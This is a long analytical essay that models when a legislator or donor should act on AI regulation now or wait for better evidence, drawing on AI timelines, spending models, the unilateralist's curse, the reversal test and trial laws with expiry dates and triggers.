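Suppose two legislators face the decision in the main example, where p is 0.55 and q is 0.7, so acting now is worth 10 units and waiting is worth 25k. The first legislator's median estimate of the time until the deadline is two years, perhaps because she finds the AI Futures forecasts convincing. The second's is 24 years, which matches the institute's experts' estimate for AGI.

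For the first legislator, the deadline has about a 29% chance of arriving each year. Waiting three years gives a k of 0.35 and is worth 8.8, so she should vote now. For the second, the yearly chance is about 3%. Waiting three years gives a k of 0.92 and is worth 22.9, so she should wait. Their best choices differ even though they have the same beliefs about whether the law is good.

If the same evidence would arrive in one year, the first legislator's k would be 0.71 and waiting would be worth 17.7, so she should wait too. In this example, waiting is better if the evidence arrives within about 1.3 times a legislator's median, which is 2.6 years for the first legislator and almost 32 years for her colleague. She should wait a year for the study even if her median were one year.

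A shorter study will probably be less accurate. But at a q of 0.6, a one-year study is still worth 10.6 to the first legislator, slightly more than voting now. She should vote at once only if q is below about 0.59. Short timelines therefore favour short waits over immediate action, unless she can't learn anything useful soon.

In real timelines, the yearly chance of reaching the deadline isn't constant. With the Metaculus median of August 2025, a constant chance would have put the 75% point around the end of 2028, about a year and a half earlier than the forecasters did. The formula may therefore exaggerate the loss from a long wait. It can also exaggerate the loss from a short one. Someone sure that the deadline will fall between two and three years from now would lose nothing by waiting one year, but would lose everything by waiting three.

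### Errors, evidence and slow measures

Short timelines also leave less time to correct mistakes. Suppose each legislator could pass the bill now and repeal it if the three-year study goes badly, and that repeal before the deadline would undo 80% of the law's effect. The option to repeal adds 11 units to the value of acting now for the legislator with the 24-year median, but only about 4 for the one with the two-year median, because on her timeline the deadline will probably come before the study is finished. She should still act now, which is worth about 14 units to her compared with 8.8 for waiting, but she can't rely much on repeal.

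Faster progress may bring some evidence sooner. If she wants to know whether AI can break into well-defended computers, she could learn more from one year of rapid progress than from five years of slow progress. But evidence about institutions doesn't speed up as much. Officials take years to become too friendly with the companies they license, however fast the models improve. So a short timeline may raise q if she is unsure what AI can do, but leave it unchanged if she is unsure who would control it.

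Many measures also take time to work. If a licensing agency needs two years to hire inspectors and write its rules, a two-year median halves the law's expected effect, while a rule that takes effect in a month keeps 97% of its effect. That is a reason to look for a faster measure. But with a constant yearly chance, the two-year start-up reduces the value of acting now and the value of waiting by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which is better. The start-up time matters more with a fixed deadline. If the law will be useless after four years and the agency needs two to start, waiting three years to pass it leaves no time for it to work.

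### Better AI as a reason to wait

AI may make later work cheaper. Suppose a donor can fund a safety project now or in a year, and the project only has to be finished before the deadline. With a median of two years until the deadline, she should wait only if the same money will accomplish at least 41% more next year. With a median of 24 years, a 3% improvement is enough.

Improvements that large might be possible in programming, though the evidence is uneven. In surveys that the AI Futures Project cites, Anthropic employees estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast and, seven months later, four times as fast. The group thinks the employees probably overestimate, and a METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low. It is harder to see why AI would cut the cost of winning over a legislative committee by 41%. Donors also can't all wait for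 new tools to make research cheaper if those tools depend on work that needs funding today.

AI may also give better advice. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. A team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. But the legislator wants to know how the future would differ if her bill passed, which is a conditional question. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse. Experts there thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters, expected gradual improvement, and hoped to have better measurements within months.

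If the median time to the deadline is two years, waiting three months for those measurements would lose about 8% of the bill's expected effect. That may be worthwhile if she would really consult the systems. Waiting years in the hope that they become trustworthy is much riskier, partly because the progress that improves them may also bring the deadline closer.

### Spending now or later

Donors have studied a similar choice in more detail. The economist Philip Trammell has modelled a "patient philanthropist", who invests money to give away more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes this philanthropist as facing constant interest rates and diminishing returns to spending, and as discounting the future only slightly, mainly because a catastrophe might make later giving useless. Saving is attractive under these assumptions because the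 fund grows and there is no deadline for the money to have an effect.

Cook and Corlouer's model includes a date when AGI arrives. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence over AI development and savings. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle of the curve. They then look for the spending plan that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

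When they assumed that success was moderately difficult, the best plan was to spend about 30% of the fund a year until 2030 if the median estimate for AGI's arrival was 2030. The rate fell to about 12% a year for a median of 2040 and 10% for 2050. They put actual spending at no more than 3%. They stress that the results depend on their own guesses, including that the fund would initially grow by 20% a year. The FTX Foundation, one of the funders they mention, collapsed within weeks of publication. But they also found that funders should increase their spending even if growth was much slower.

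An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, lets donors change their spending only once a decade to keep the calculation manageable, so it can't help anyone choose between waiting one year and waiting three.

The case for faster spending that Cook and Corlouer draw from their model doesn't apply directly to a disputed bill, because more research and more influence always help in the model. It gives a donor a reason to move quickly on projects she is confident about, but not on a campaign that may backfire. Saved money is also more flexible than a postponed bill, since she can spend it later on something nobody has thought of yet.

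Even in this model, short timelines don't always favour spending. In a few cases, the funder should save in case AGI comes late, despite expecting it soon. This happens when success is unlikely without decades of preparation, the discount rate is low, and influence either stays affordable or doesn't matter much.

### Waiting for an alarm

Cook and Corlouer also consider a "fire alarm", a period just before AGI when the funder knows when it will arrive and can spend heavily on last-minute work. A six-month alarm raised the value of the best plan by 36%, and a one-year alarm by 56%. Expecting an alarm made it better to spend more beforehand.

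Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that there will be no fire alarm for AGI, meaning no event that makes it socially acceptable to act. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking panicky, and that a fire alarm gets them out of a building because each person knows that everyone else has heard it and won't think them foolish. He argues that without such an alarm for AGI, people who wait for worry about AI to become respectable will wait too long.

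Grace (2021) agrees that embarrassment probably makes people too slow to act, but doubts that alarms solve the problem even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and people surrounded by unconcerned actors still stayed put. She thinks societies usually respond to danger as evidence builds, discussion spreads, and a few people risk looking foolish early. They can act at any point in that process, so they don't have to choose between acting before they are convinced and waiting until it is too late. She recommends that people correct for their bias towards calm and try to reduce it in others.

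The reaction to METR's report partly fits both views. Evidence did build up, and several forecasters moved their dates by years. But within the same month, other informed people called that an overreaction or argued that progress in real work was much slower, so the report didn't produce the shared certainty that Yudkowsky's alarm would.

For the legislator, the dispute is mainly about how to wait. If she intends to act "when it becomes obvious", Yudkowsky's argument applies to her, and she may never act. She can avoid this by setting a date for her decision. She couldn't tell from an alarm, even a clear one, whether licences would make the arrival of AGI safer.

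### When she doesn't know which timeline is right

If the legislator thinks the two-year and 24-year medians are equally credible, she should average the two values of k, which gives 0.64 for a three-year wait. Averaging the medians instead would give 13 years and a k of 0.85, which is far too optimistic because it understates the chance that the deadline comes soon.

With a k of 0.64, waiting is worth about 15.9, so she should wait. She should vote now only if she is more than about 92% confident in the short timeline. The threshold is high because waiting three years is only about 1 unit worse than acting if the short timeline is right, while acting now is about 13 units worse than waiting if the long one is right.

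But that conclusion depends heavily on her being able to pass the bill later. If she also has only a 51% chance of getting it through the legislature in three years, regardless of how AI develops, every value of k falls by about half. She should then vote now if she gives the short timeline more than about a 24% chance. Two people who both think the long timeline is more likely could still disagree about whether to wait, because only one of them expects to have the votes later.

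*Quickly, There's No Time* recommends plans that won't fail, whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. If we again leave the politics aside, a one-year study with a q of 0.6 meets that standard. It is worth 10.6 on the short timeline and 14.6 on the long one, more than acting now in both cases. The three-year study has a higher average value than the one-year study, 15.9 compared with 12.6, but it is worse than acting now on the short timeline.

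She may not have to choose between the two studies at the start. She can begin the longer one, ask for results after a year, and then decide whether to continue. If the deadline hasn't arrived by then, that alone should lower her confidence in the short timeline from 50% to about 42%, and new evidence about the pace of AI could move it much further in either direction.

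## Why doing nothing is not a neutral choice

The model still leaves out the effects of the delay itself. Companies, officials and campaigners will notice that the legislator has put off the vote, and some will behave differently because of it.

### What happens during a delay

If she postpones the licensing bill, somebody else may act in her place. A colleague may introduce his own bill, or a group of companies may write a voluntary code and ask the legislature to accept it. The replacement might be better than her bill, in which case she does some good by stepping aside. It might also be a weak code that satisfies most voters and changes little. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) makes a similar argument about AI development as a whole in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He thinks that if Americans wait, they may get a "more Chinese" version of the problem of making AI safe.

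Companies and their customers also form habits while no law requires them to act differently. Hospitals might come to rely on an AI model that nobody has tested properly, and find it harder to give up each year. Or the leading companies might agree on a sound way to test their models and start using it voluntarily.

The people and money the legislator isn't using will go elsewhere too. Her best advisers might spend the three years on a bill about screening DNA orders and do more good there, or they might take jobs at companies that oppose licensing. A donor who holds back a grant may earn enough interest to fund a larger project, or lose everything in a collapse like the FTX Foundation's.

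A visible delay also influences what other people believe. In the smoke experiment, most students stayed in their seats when the people beside them seemed unconcerned. Similarly, legislators elsewhere may take her delay as a sign that licensing can wait, and companies that don't want the rule can quote her doubts. But if she announces which findings would change her vote, she may give researchers a reason to look for them, and officials who thought she was an alarmist may listen more carefully when she returns to the issue.

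### The delay's own effects in the model

Let w stand for the effect of waiting itself, which may be positive or negative. Waiting is then worth

k[pqG − (1−p)(1−q)L] + w.

When the legislator compares waiting with voting today, w covers every difference between the two except the law's own effects, which G, L and k already describe. To avoid counting a colleague's law twice, she lowers k if it makes hers less useful and includes in w only the good or harm it does by itself. The value of w also depends on which options she compares. If the colleague would pass the same law whether she postponed her bill or dropped it, his law adds nothing to w when she compares those two.

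In the main example, p is 0.55 and q is 0.7. If k is 0.6, waiting is worth 15 + w and voting now is worth 10, so she should wait unless w is below −5. That margin is small compared with the 100 units of good or harm the law could do. Suppose her delay creates a 30% chance that a colleague passes a law that does 20 units of good, and a 20% chance that he passes one that does 40 units of harm. Then w is 6 − 8 = −2, and waiting is still better. If the chance of the harmful law is 30% instead, w is −6 and she should vote now.

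Often she will have no such figures. Suppose she can say only that w lies between −20 and +20. If she treats every value in that range as equally likely, the mean of w is zero and waiting is still worth 15 on average, though there is a 37.5% chance that w is below −5 and she would have done better to vote at once.

She gets a different answer if she has imprecise probabilities and thinks that no weighting of the range is justified. Waiting is then worth anything from −5 to 35, compared with 10 for voting now. Neither option is better for every probability in the range, so under maximality she may choose either. Two legislators who agree on every fact about the bill can therefore disagree about whether there is any reason to wait, if only one of them is willing to average over the range.

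Even the second legislator only needs grounds for ruling out a w below −5, and she can have those without knowing whether w is good or bad. If the range ran from −4 to +20, waiting would be better at every value in it. She might narrow the range by finding out whether her colleague really has a bill ready, or by getting her advisers to agree to stay.

### When both options have an unknown sign

One argument is that doubt about whether an intervention helps or harms is never a reason to wait. A delay also changes the far future in ways nobody can foresee. If we are clueless about the total effects of the law, we are also clueless about those of the delay, so putting off the vote doesn't let us escape our doubt. DiGiovanni accepts this symmetry.

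Doubt alone gives her no reason to wait. If she learns nothing from the study and the law keeps its full effect, waiting is worth 10 + w, so she has reason to prefer it only if she has reason to think w is positive. A good study can still make waiting the better choice.

The legislator can also be more uncertain about one option than the other. A law that reorganises an industry for decades might have much larger unforeseen effects than three years of hearings. She can still justify the delay if she has good evidence that w is small compared with what she will learn, but she can't assume that w is small just because she will do very little in those three years.

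Many people still feel that inaction deserves special treatment, and some of their reasons are serious.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Doing harm seems worse than allowing it. Pushing a stranger into a river is worse than failing to pull him out, even if he drowns either way. If an official abuses the powers that the licensing law gives him, the legislator helped to bring that about, whereas she only failed to prevent a disaster caused by an unlicensed company.

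This distinction can change her decision. If she gives twice as much weight to harm the law causes as to harm it prevents, passing the bill now is worth −35 instead of 10. With k at 0.6 and w at zero, waiting for the study is worth 6.9, which is better than either passing the bill now or dropping it.

The extra weight comes from a moral view, though, and isn't evidence about what the law will do. That view also applies less well to a legislator than to a passer-by, because voters elected her partly to protect them. A lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown can't defend himself by saying he didn't push her in. Delaying is sometimes an act too, since the legislator has to do something to postpone a bill that is already on the calendar.

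The distinction also becomes unworkable if it covers harms that nobody can foresee. Helping an old lady across the road changes who is born, and some of those people will hurt others. Anyone who gave extra weight to every harm that followed from her acts would avoid doing almost anything.

Some of the preference for inaction may be a mistake. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord cite psychological research on "omission bias", a tendency to prefer a harmful result of doing nothing to a less harmful result of acting. People show this bias even when no moral rule against acting seems to apply.

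### Huemer's case for passivity

Another reason for doing nothing is that we know too little to do anything useful. Michael Huemer's *In Praise of Passivity* (2012) argues that voters, activists and political leaders are often ignorant of basic facts, and that even experts understand little about how society works. Political knowledge is hard to get, and people have too little motivation to get it. A commentary with the same title quotes his comparison of political actors with medieval doctors, whose remedies were nearly all useless or harmful. Huemer concludes that the wisest course is often to stop trying to solve society's problems.

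In the model, this is mainly a claim about p. If most political remedies fail, the legislator should start with a low probability that her law is good and raise it only on strong evidence. If p is 0.45, for example, she shouldn't pass the bill now, but a good study could still make waiting worthwhile. Huemer could answer that a study of society would be as unreliable as the remedies. If so, q is close to 0.5, and she should drop the bill unless the delay has some other benefit.

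The comparison with medicine has limits. A medieval patient was often better off without a doctor because the body recovers from many illnesses by itself. Huemer's advice fits AI only if a society that leaves the technology alone also tends to recover when something goes wrong. Sometimes it will, since companies fix products that lose them customers. But if a dangerous model leaks, nobody can repair the damage that way.

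The commentary points out that passivity also differs from keeping things as they are. Governments already intervene in AI, for example by subsidising chip production, and a consistently passive legislator would have to consider ending those subsidies. The companies building AI are changing society too, and they understand it no better than she does. Huemer's advice is for political actors, but the ignorance he describes would be just as good a reason for a company to hold back.

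### When anyone can act alone

The "unilateralist's curse" is a more precise reason for caution. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want the common good and could each launch the same initiative alone. If they all act on their own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than it should, because only one person has to overestimate its value. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

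For example, suppose five research groups have each found a way to remove the safeguards from a popular AI model and must decide whether to publish it. Publication is equally likely to do 100 units of good, by helping people fix the flaw, or 100 units of harm. Each group judges correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The table compares four ways to decide.

| Who decides | Chance of publication if it is good | Chance of publication if it is harmful | Average gain |
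|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 80% | 20% | 30 |
| Any of the five can publish | Almost 100% | 67% | 16 |
| A majority of the five | 94% | 6% | 44 |
| Any of the five can block publication | 33% | Almost 0% | 16 |

If any of five groups can publish a harmful result alone, and each wrongly decides to publish 20% of the time, all five will hold back only 33% of the time. The result is therefore published 67% of the time.

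But too many vetoes are as bad as too many people who can act. If any group can block publication, the most pessimistic group decides, most good publications never happen, and the average gain is again 16. The licensing bill needs a majority, so the legislator has little reason to hold back because of the curse. If a single committee chair can block the bill, the legislator should worry more that a good bill won't pass.

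Even where the curse applies, waiting isn't necessarily the remedy. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which says that people who could act alone should give weight to the others' judgement. Five research groups might be able to compare their views in a week. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, says that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support the principle. Conformity will work badly if the majority tends to share a mistake, a possibility the example excludes by assuming that the groups err independently.

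### Whether acting is the bigger gamble

The future is uncertain even without the licensing law. Passing the law looks like a gamble because we count doing nothing as zero and measure from there, so the law could do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm.

Suppose AI is equally likely to prove dangerous or manageable. Without the law, the future is worth −500 if AI is dangerous and +500 if it is manageable. With the law, it is worth −400 or +400, because licensing prevents some of the harm but also some of the benefit. Compared with no law, the legislator gains 100 units if AI is dangerous and loses 100 if it is manageable. But the law narrows the gap between the best and worst outcomes from 1,000 units to 800, so someone who dislikes risk should prefer it.

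The law might instead make a disaster worse and a good future better, giving −600 or +600. It would still add or subtract 100, but it would now make the future riskier. A legislator who dislikes risk and is choosing between acting and doing nothing therefore has to consider both how much the law might change and whether it would help most in the futures that are otherwise worst.

Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar argument, that improving human intelligence is too risky. They grant that it can be prudent to leave things alone if the likely gains are small and the possible losses large. But uncertain consequences may also be much better than anyone expected, and people may overlook this because disasters are easier to imagine. Even someone averse to risk should count the dangers a change would remove as well as those it would create.

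### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord also propose a way to detect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They describe an experiment in which students randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had. In a survey of Californian electricity customers, about 60% of those with reliable service preferred it to the alternatives, and 58% of those with less reliable but cheaper service preferred theirs. Fewer than 6% of each group wanted the other group's service.

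Someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction can apply the reversal test by asking whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If she thinks it would, she is claiming that the present value is better than the values on either side of it, and she has to explain why. Most quantities have only a few values that are better than those on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

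We can apply this to the date of a vote. Suppose the legislature will vote on licensing in three years and somebody proposes voting now. If the legislator objects, she should ask whether she would also object to delaying the vote by another three years. She may have a good reason to reject both changes. In the earlier example, where evidence improved while control declined, deciding after three years was better than deciding now or after six. But if her only reason is that the vote is already scheduled for three years from now, she is probably biased towards the existing date.

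Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test for people who object to a change because it would be disruptive. They imagine that a poison in the water is going to dull everyone's mind, so people take a gene therapy to offset it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at first. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even if the water had never been poisoned.

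Suppose a court strikes down an existing rule on AI testing, the legislator passes the licensing law to replace it, and a higher court then restores the rule. If she would keep both, she seems to think that more supervision is better than the original amount, and she should explain why she wanted to delay the licensing law before the first ruling. If she would repeal the licensing law, she should explain why the original amount was right.

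The test does little to challenge someone who doesn't know whether an earlier vote would be better or worse, because she isn't claiming that the present date is best. It is also less conclusive for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, and three years may be a large change when AI is advancing quickly.

### From "nobody knows" to "it will be fine"

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the cruder mistake of arguing that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He accuses Cowen of reasoning this way about AI in the essay on turning back, which first appeared on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023).

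Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the destruction of humanity. He thought that people who keep arguing about the future become too pessimistic, because destruction is much easier to describe than the many ways a society might adapt. He concluded that "we should take the plunge".

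Alexander tries to find a sound argument in this and rejects three candidates. The first is that almost nothing has ever threatened to kill everyone, so AI probably won't either. He replies that this depends on what we compare AI with. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but he says each more intelligent species in our ancestry wiped out its predecessor. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. But anyone can invent more outcomes, and they needn't be equally likely. The third is that we should ignore a danger until somebody proves it. He compares this to people dismissing human-to-human spread of the new coronavirus because there was "no evidence" for it.

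Alexander's own rule is also open to question. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but the probability she gives depends on how she divides up the possibilities, as with the colour of the book on the shelf. Alexander doesn't use that rule for extinction from AI, which he gives a 33% chance after thinking about the arguments.

Cowen's position is more reasonable than the fallacy. He supports research on making AI safe and has funded some of it. He also argues that "ongoing stasis" isn't an option. Most living Americans have known only a period of relative safety and slow technological change, and he thinks that period is ending whatever they do about AI, so they can choose only between a turbulent future with the benefits of AI and one that may lack them. None of Alexander's three candidates includes this argument. Cowen is right that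 holding back on AI wouldn't keep the world as it is.

But that doesn't show that going ahead is better. To conclude that it is, Cowen has to judge that turbulence with faster AI would be better than turbulence with slower AI, although he thinks nobody can predict the longer-term effects of such a technology. He says he expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms considerably, which is a prediction about those effects.

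He also holds one side to a higher standard than the other. According to a podcast description reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. Concern for liberty is a good reason to want strong evidence for licensing. But uncertainty about the risk isn't evidence that AI will be safe without licensing. The legislator would make the same mistake if she took uncertainty about her law's effects as evidence that waiting is harmless.

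### Better than nothing

Someone who accepts all this might look for an intervention that is better than doing nothing on every reasonable view. DiGiovanni points out that such an intervention may still be no better than one that fails this test.

Suppose the legislator can support a rule on reporting AI incidents, support the licensing bill, or do neither. Two readings of the evidence seem reasonable, and she sees no justified way to weight them.

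| Option | Value on the first reading | Value on the second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting rule | +1 | +5 |
| Licensing bill | +20 | −10 |

The reporting rule is better than doing nothing on both readings, while the licensing bill is better than doing nothing only on the first. The bill is better than the rule on the first reading and worse on the second, so the consequences give her no reason to choose the rule over the bill. She does have a reason to choose the rule over doing nothing, so being unable to rank the rule against the bill doesn't make inaction acceptable here.

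The reporting rule can even lose its advantage over doing nothing on some readings. Suppose the legislature has time for only one AI bill and will pass the licensing bill if she does nothing. Getting the reporting rule passed instead gains 15 units on the second reading but loses 19 on the first, because on that reading the licensing bill would have been very good.

DiGiovanni raises a problem with waiting to learn. Suppose the legislator will later support the licensing bill if she does nothing now, but will find and support the reporting rule if she studies the subject. Studying would lead her to an option that is better than nothing, but she would have no reason to think it better than the licensing bill she would otherwise have supported. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the case is oversimplified, but someone who delays in order to find an intervention with a positive sign should still also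 ask what she would have done without the delay.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

A method called bracketing might still let her decide. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton et al., 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, proposes that people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest.

They illustrate the method with a choice between two charities. A donation to the Against Malaria Foundation gives one child 10 units of benefit by preventing malaria, while a donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation gives another child 1 unit by granting a wish. But saving lives might increase the population and use up resources. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% after the Make-A-Wish donation but anything from 30% to 80% after the malaria donation.

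If the donor counts everyone, the Make-A-Wish donation is worth 6 units and the malaria donation is worth anywhere from −60 to 15, so neither is better across the whole range. This is entirely due to the effects on future generations. If she sets those effects aside, the malaria donation is worth 10 units and the Make-A-Wish donation is worth 1, so she gives to the malaria charity.

Kollin and colleagues consider two ways of deciding whom to set aside. In the "bottom-up" version, the donor sets aside each person for whom she can't tell which option is better. That can lead to a plainly bad choice. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and either Bob or Carol 10 units, depending on an event of unknown probability. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Carol gets nothing from A. B always does more good in total, by 20 units to 11. But nobody can tell which option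 is better for Bob or for Carol individually, so the bottom-up method sets them both aside and picks A because it is better for Ann.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a "top-down" version, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so the method picks B. If there are several such groups and the better option differs between them, the method may give no answer.

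Bracketing gives inaction no special status. Suppose the legislator's doubt about w concerns only people in the distant future, while the other figures, 15 for waiting and 10 for voting now, measure effects on people she can make judgements about. If she sets the distant future aside, she should wait. But much of the law's effect may fall on distant generations, which she would also have to set aside. If the remaining effects were worth 3 units for voting now and 2 for waiting, she should vote now.

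Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing generally favours helping people in the near future, since we are usually more clueless about the far future. But that needn't rule out work on AI. If uncontrolled AI could kill people within a few years, the legislator could count a reduction in that danger in favour of licensing, provided she had good grounds for expecting it. DiGiovanni doubts that we can have such grounds when events are as unfamiliar as the arrival of superintelligence, even if they are near.

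One objection to the method is that its rankings can be circular. It might rank B above A, C above B, and A above C, because it sets aside different people in each comparison. Someone who followed these rankings one step at a time could make a series of trades that left her worse off. Kollin and colleagues avoid this with a version of the method for sequences of choices. It first excludes plans that ordinary comparisons of expected value would rule out.

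Kollin and colleagues are less confident about cases where a person can gather information before choosing, as the legislator can. Her study might let her judge effects on future generations that she must now set aside. But if those generations would benefit most from the study, bracketing may give her no reason to carry it out. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not support learning even where learning seems to be required.

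## Measures that produce evidence or keep options open

Besides passing the licensing bill, dropping it or putting it off, the legislator could take a smaller step this year that would help her or her successor make a better decision later. Some measures produce evidence, some build the ability to act, and some limit the damage if an action proves to be a mistake.

Disclosure duties, safety tests and small trials produce evidence. In 2024, for example, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies building the most advanced AI to report their safety test results and how they protect their models' weights from theft. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) estimates that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

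Governments can build their ability to act by hiring staff and creating legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart and deliberately recruits researchers from the leading AI companies. If British ministers decide to regulate, the government will already employ people who understand the models.

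Expiry dates, review clauses and triggers (conditions that must be met before a rule takes effect) limit mistakes. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires regular reviews and lets officials update some of its lists without a new law.

In the model, better evidence raises the signal accuracy, q. Staff and powers raise the retained share, k, because a government that has them can still act effectively after a delay. An expiry date raises the reversible share, u.

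### Evidence that appears only after acting

Suppose watching events for three years would give the legislator a q of only 0.6. With p at 0.55 and 100 units at stake either way, waiting is worth 15 times k, so it is worth at most 15 even if the law keeps its whole effect.

She could instead pass the law on a trial basis. Companies would have to apply for licences and officials would have to decide who gets them, so researchers could study what happens. If this raises q to 0.7, and she can undo 80% of the law's effect after a bad result, the trial is worth 10 + (15 × 0.8) = 22. When both options gave her the same evidence, waiting was better if k was above 0.88. Here the trial is better at every value of k, and would be as long as she could undo more than a third of the law's effect.

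She might prefer a smaller trial. Suppose she applies the law to a tenth of the industry, gets the same evidence, and then extends or repeals it. If k is 0.8 for the rest of the industry, this is worth (0.1 × 22) + (0.9 × 0.8 × 25), or 20.2. That is slightly less than trying the whole law, because most of the benefit comes later. But the small trial is much better if the harm is hard to undo. If repeal would undo 80% of the good and only 20% of the harm, the full law is worth at most 10, while the small trial is still worth about 18.

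These figures assume that the trial addresses her real doubt. A partial trial could show how long officials take to issue licences and how many small companies give up, but not what a few licensed companies would do with control of the whole market, because they wouldn't have it. It also couldn't cover a tenth of the leading companies, because there are only five. She might have to limit the trial to one kind of model, or treat her state's law as a trial for the rest of the country. Other legislatures could then learn from it without taking the risk themselves, though none of them will learn anything if they all wait for another to go first.

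### Expiry dates and triggers

Passing a law on trial keeps options open only if the legislature would repeal it after a bad result. If opposition from the licensed companies left only a 40% chance of repeal, passing the whole law on trial would be worth 14.8 instead of 22.

With an expiry date, the law ends unless the legislature renews it. Suppose legislators would let the law lapse 95% of the time after a bad result, but would also fail to renew it 20% of the time after a good one. The law is then worth 17.4, so the expiry date helps. The expiry date would stop helping if legislators failed to renew the law more than about a third of the time after a good result.

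Legislators may also renew a bad law because they don't know what it has done. The section of the Patriot Act that the National Security Agency used to collect phone records was originally due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it several times, mostly while the programme was secret. An expiry date would be more useful to the legislator if her law also required an independent body to report publicly on its effects before the renewal vote.

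She could instead pass the licensing law today with a trigger, so that it takes effect only if an independent body makes a finding she has specified. She would not need to win a second vote. When she relied on a policy window staying open or reopening, k was 0.51 and waiting was worth 12.75. If a trigger raised k to 0.9, the same evidence would make waiting worth 22.5. A trigger can also win support from people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous, since they may still agree on what to do if it does.

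But the finding has to bear on whether the law would help. If the trigger were an AI system helping somebody build a biological weapon, the law would take effect once AI had proved dangerous, even if officials couldn't be trusted with licensing. She might therefore add a second condition about the licensing agency, for example that courts can review its decisions. A company that knows which test result would bring the law into force also has a reason not to run the test.

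Triggers and thresholds can become obsolete too. SB 1047 set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one of the best models of its day. Winter and Bullock point out that DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. They would let an agency update such definitions. They also note that the fixed sum was probably meant to reassure small companies, and an agency that can update a definition can extend the law to companies the legislature meant to exempt.

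### A company's pilot and a government's

Businesses face a similar problem when they consider installing AI that may soon be outdated. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy AI now, wait, or run a pilot. If it deploys now, it earns money at once but benefits only in part from any later improvement in AI. If it waits, it can see how good AI becomes before spending anything. If it runs a pilot, it earns nothing at first, but its staff learn skills that make a later deployment more valuable.

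In one example, the company expects AI to become 80% more useful, and a system installed today would capture a fifth of that improvement. The pilot is worth 0.117 in arbitrary units, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying. If the installed system could capture four-fifths of the improvement, deploying would be the best option, worth 0.358. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI companies, chose these numbers for illustration.

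A pilot is better than waiting if and only if the expected improvement in the later decision outweighs the pilot's drawbacks. A company that builds an impressive demonstration may therefore get little from it if the staff learn nothing they can use with the next model. Likewise, if officials in a licensing trial learn only how to inspect this year's models, they may have to start again in three years.

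Tewari also repeats a warning from earlier research on business strategy that not every delay is a real option. The company needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose in the meantime, and a decision to make at the end. The legislator may have none of these, because she could lose the votes she needs to act later, a catastrophe could happen while she waits, and she may not know what finding would change her mind. She can at least fix the last problem by writing down beforehand which results would lead her to extend the law and which would lead her to end it.

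The other two are harder for a government than for a company. If AI disappoints the company in the model, the company doesn't deploy it and loses at most the cost of the pilot. More uncertainty about future AI therefore makes waiting and piloting more attractive to the company, which can profit from good surprises and ignore bad ones. A government can't escape a catastrophe by declining to regulate, so more uncertainty can make waiting more dangerous for the legislator. She also needs other people's votes to act later, whereas the company can decide for itself.

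In the model, the company's pilot gives its staff a known amount of skill but doesn't show whether AI will be good or bad for the company. The result is therefore more direct support for building the ability to act than for running experiments to learn whether a law helps or harms.

### Demanding evidence first

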